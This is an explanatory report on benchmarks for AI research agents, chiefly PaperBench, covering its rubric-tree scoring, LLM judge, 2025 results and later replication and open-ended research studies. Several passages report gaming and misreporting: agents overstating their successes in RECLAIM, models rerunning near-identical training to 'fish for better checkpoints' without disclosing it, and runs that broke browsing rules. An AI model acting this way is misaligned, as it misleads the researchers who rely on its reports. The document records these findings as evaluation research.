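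Changes of scaffold have often mattered more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first Famou-Agent scored 43.6%, 16 points below its successor. Chen and colleagues ran a controlled test on MLE-bench Lite, using the same models throughout. Their agent keeps a list of what might be holding back performance and runs experiments to test each possibility. After five evaluated solutions, it had won medals in 66.7% of competitions, compared with 30.3% for a plain loop of writing and revising code. Stored experience can have a similar effect. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes an agent that won medals in 40.9% of the Lite competitions from a cold start and 77.3% after building up a library of skills over several rounds. The second figure includes the benefit of those extra rounds, so it is a poor guide to how the agent would initially perform on an unfamiliar problem.

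Agents have also become better at using hardware. The ScienceFlow Team estimated from its records that a limit of one GPU would have reduced its score from 70.2% to 63.6%, whereas the 2024 agents showed no clear gain from a second GPU. Most entries now use faster chips than the original A10, but the effect of those chips cannot be separated out from the published scores.

In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that a model that could solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. Agents now win medals in about three-quarters of the competitions, but harder tests suggest that the prediction was too optimistic. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, 2026) tested AIDE and two other scaffolds from the MLE-bench leaderboard on medical imaging challenges, using models including GPT-5. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. One of the scaffolds,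 R&D-Agent, had won medals in 35.1% of MLE-bench competitions with GPT-5. All three scaffolds predate the leading systems of 2026, which might do better.

Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench to study the risk that automated engineering could speed up AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Owen answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

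## PaperBench: testing whether agents can replicate research

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, gives an agent a published machine learning paper to replicate, rather than a clean dataset and a score to raise, as in a Kaggle competition. The agent has to work out the method, write the code, run the experiments and get the same results, which takes a human expert at least several days.

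Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) proposed *PaperBench* as a measure of model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and for similar policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They published the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, later that year. Aung is fourth of the thirteen authors and one of eight credited with equal contributions. The paper does not specify which parts of the work were his.

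### From paper to score

The 20 papers were Spotlight or Oral presentations at the previous year's ICML. OpenAI used GPT-4o to filter out papers that needed several machines, closed models or new data from human participants. OpenAI then approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. The benchmark therefore favours research that can run on a single machine, which excludes much of the work that goes into training the largest models.

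An agent receives the paper and a note from its authors clarifying ambiguities. It may browse the web but not look at the authors' code or other people's replications. OpenAI searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, found 10 violations in 646 runs and scored those runs zero. The agent must write its code from scratch, including a script called `reproduce.sh` that runs all the experiments.

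When the agent finishes, OpenAI copies its code to a fresh machine with one GPU and runs the script there. This separates results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in. The scripts could run for up to 12 hours, but the average one took 5.5 minutes, so few agents can have attempted close to a full set of experiments.

OpenAI then grades the attempt against a rubric of specific, weighted requirements, which the agent never sees. Two research engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's authors checked it, which took many tens of hours per paper. Each rubric is a tree whose top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This divides into narrower requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these narrowest requirements, called leaves.

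A code development leaf passes if the code appears to implement some part of the method correctly. An execution leaf passes if the script actually ran a particular step, and a result match leaf passes if the output agrees with a finding in the paper. Each leaf scores 1 or 0. Every requirement above the leaves takes the weighted average of those directly below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

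where s is the score of each lower requirement and w is its weight, which reflects importance rather than difficulty. An invented rubric with seven leaves might look like this:

| Requirement | Weight | Leaves, with their weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code implements the method | 2 | Model (2) passes, training loop (1) passes, baseline (1) fails | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| The experiments run | 1 | Main experiment (1) passes, comparison (1) fails | 1/2 = 0.50 |
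| The results match | 1 | Main result (1) fails, comparison (1) fails | 0/2 = 0 |

The overall score is (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.50 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.50, so this agent gets 50% without reproducing any results. Starace and colleagues chose partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. A replication score is therefore not the share of findings an agent has confirmed, and only 566 of the 8,316 leaves check results.

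The benchmark's main score is the average over the 20 papers, each counting equally, so the rubric with 1,963 leaves, almost a quarter of the total, counts for only a twentieth of the score.

### The language-model judge

In early trials, human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. OpenAI therefore built a judge from a language model, o3-mini, which grades one leaf at a time. It reads the paper, the requirement and the relevant parts of the submission, then gives a pass or a fail with reasons. If the code is too long to read in full, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten.

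The researchers checked the judge's decisions against those of people who graded partial replications of five papers by hand. The judge agreed with the human graders on 83% of leaves, compared with 48% for random marking. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrong passes and missed ones and is 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.83. Grading one submission cost about $66 with this judge and $830 with the larger o1 model, whose F1 score was only slightly higher, at 0.84. OpenAI put the cost of a human expert at $1,200.

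The judge did worse than its average on code development leaves, where it has to decide whether code is correct by reading it. Its F1 score was only 0.72 on these leaves, compared with 0.94 on result match leaves. Agents earned nearly all their points on code development. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but a judge that was too generous towards plausible-looking code would inflate every agent's score.

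This matters even more for PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that skips the fresh run and grades only the code. It needs no GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper. A full evaluation of o1 cost about $8,000 before grading, and Starace and colleagues expected Code-Dev to halve that. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so they recommend Code-Dev as a rough first indication.

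### The 2025 scores

OpenAI ran each model three times on every paper, with up to 12 hours per run. BasicAgent, the main scaffold, let a model end a run early. IterativeAgent removed that option and prompted the model to take one small step at a time.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | Not tested |
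| GPT-4o | 4.1% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

With BasicAgent, every model except Claude often quit early, either treating the work as finished or stopping at a problem it could not solve. IterativeAgent, which forced models to continue, nearly doubled o1's score and put it ahead of Claude. Claude did worse with IterativeAgent, and Starace and colleagues suspected that they had tuned the prompts in a way that suited OpenAI's models. Because the ranking changed with the scaffold, it is weak evidence of which model was the better researcher.

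With IterativeAgent, o1 could write much of the code for a paper but could rarely get all of it to run. By weight, it passed 43.3% of the code development requirements, 4.5% of the execution requirements and none of the results requirements.

For comparison, OpenAI recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. It collected three attempts to replicate each of four papers, matching people to the papers they felt most confident about. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. The participants worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

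At first o1 was ahead. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour, when the humans were probably still reading, but then improved very little. The humans overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers that humans worked on for 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1 in a 36-hour run.

The size of that gap is uncertain because the comparison uses the best of three human attempts but o1's average, and the humans had more time. The early plateau is better evidence of a real difference, because o1 had 35 more hours and improved little. The agents' failures also look less severe beside the human scores, since even the best human attempts earned only 8.9% of the credit for matching results.

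Starace and colleagues also noted that the original code for almost all the papers is online, so later models could have been trained on it. They added that the rubrics may contain loopholes an agent could exploit, and take so much work to write that other teams would struggle to make more.

### Replication in 2026

Later benchmarks address some of these problems. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out that PaperBench withholds the code for every paper, so it cannot show what difference the code makes. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another machine learning conference, and gave agents whatever each paper's authors had released.

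RECLAIM also does not use a rubric tree. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result in advance, such as a test accuracy of 79.42%, and an agent succeeded if its own experiment came close enough to it. A language model traced each reported number back to the run that produced it. Measured against human graders, its verdicts had an F1 score of 0.82, about the same as PaperBench's judge, which graded single leaves of the rubric rather than whole results.

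In RECLAIM, the best agent reproduced 41% of the papers when the authors had released their code, data and trained model. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself and 15% when it also had to write the code. The last condition is closest to PaperBench, but the 15% is not comparable with a PaperBench score because RECLAIM's success rate doesn't count partial replications.

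The agents again stopped early, and failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents' reports of success were also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, of which the audit confirmed at most 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 but had 27.

These figures do not show what the strongest models can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini due to cost. They also had no human attempts for comparison. The result for their best overall agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is still informative, because the same model powered ScienceFlow, one of the strongest agents on MLE-bench. ScienceFlow had a much more elaborate scaffold, which must explain some of the difference. Replication is also more restrictive, because an agent has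 to follow the paper's method and reach its number, while a Kaggle agent can use any method that scores well.

Training specifically for replication seems to help. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, an agent has an hour to recreate the experiment behind a hidden results figure. A language model wrote the rubrics, avoiding the labour that limited PaperBench. They then trained Faraday, a fairly small model that uses GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from scientific fields outside its training, with average scores 6% and 8% higher.

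Faraday learned from the same kind of judge that scored it, so part of its advantage could come from learning the judge's preferences. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but in the cases they reviewed, the judge had already ranked it higher. GPT-5.5 did better under Faraday's direction than alone, which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in planning and checking experiments.

Agents have made the most progress on replication tasks where they have the least to rebuild. CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun code that a paper's authors have released and that is known to work, is now effectively saturated, according to Salunkhe and colleagues.

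### From replication to original research

An agent replicating a paper starts with a description of the method and the expected results. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, the agent has a score to improve but must find the method itself. Owen reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO's, a recent human-designed technique that neither model had seen.

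GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous count, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help. Both models also repeated near-identical training runs so that chance would raise their scores. In Fable 5's notes, this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This wasn't clear from either write-up, so a researcher would have to check all the work before using it.

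In further tests by Epoch AI, the newer model GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, which it had probably learned about in training, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. A model given the text of the paper also fell short. These tests covered only one paper, but the results suggest that implementing a known idea remained difficult for models far stronger than those in the original PaperBench study.

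In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even less to start from. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers, whose answers the agent could not have found online, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write a conference paper on each. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for GPUs. The original researchers then reviewed the results, since they knew the questions well.

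They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical fault themselves, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The agents' early hypotheses resembled the researchers' own, but the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

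AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims rather than redesigning the experiments, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to inflate results.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the same question in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold failed in much the same way. The common weakness is judging whether the evidence is good enough and when to start again. PaperBench tests this only lightly because researchers have already made those decisions in the papers that agents replicate.

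Evaluations of particular models have reached similar conclusions. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. FutureSearch reports that Gemini 4 Argon, released in the autumn, reached neither of Google's thresholds for automating or accelerating machine learning research, according to the company's model card.

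AI can still speed up research a great deal without completing whole projects alone. METR examined this from inside Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

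Designing tests like PaperBench is also research, and agents do it poorly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to devise new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

### Aung's work after PaperBench

An online bibliography lists one later work by Aung, a March 2026 paper on AI agents and cyber attacks. The entry gives no affiliation, so it does not show whether he was still at OpenAI. No official page naming his current employer has turned up, though one may exist.
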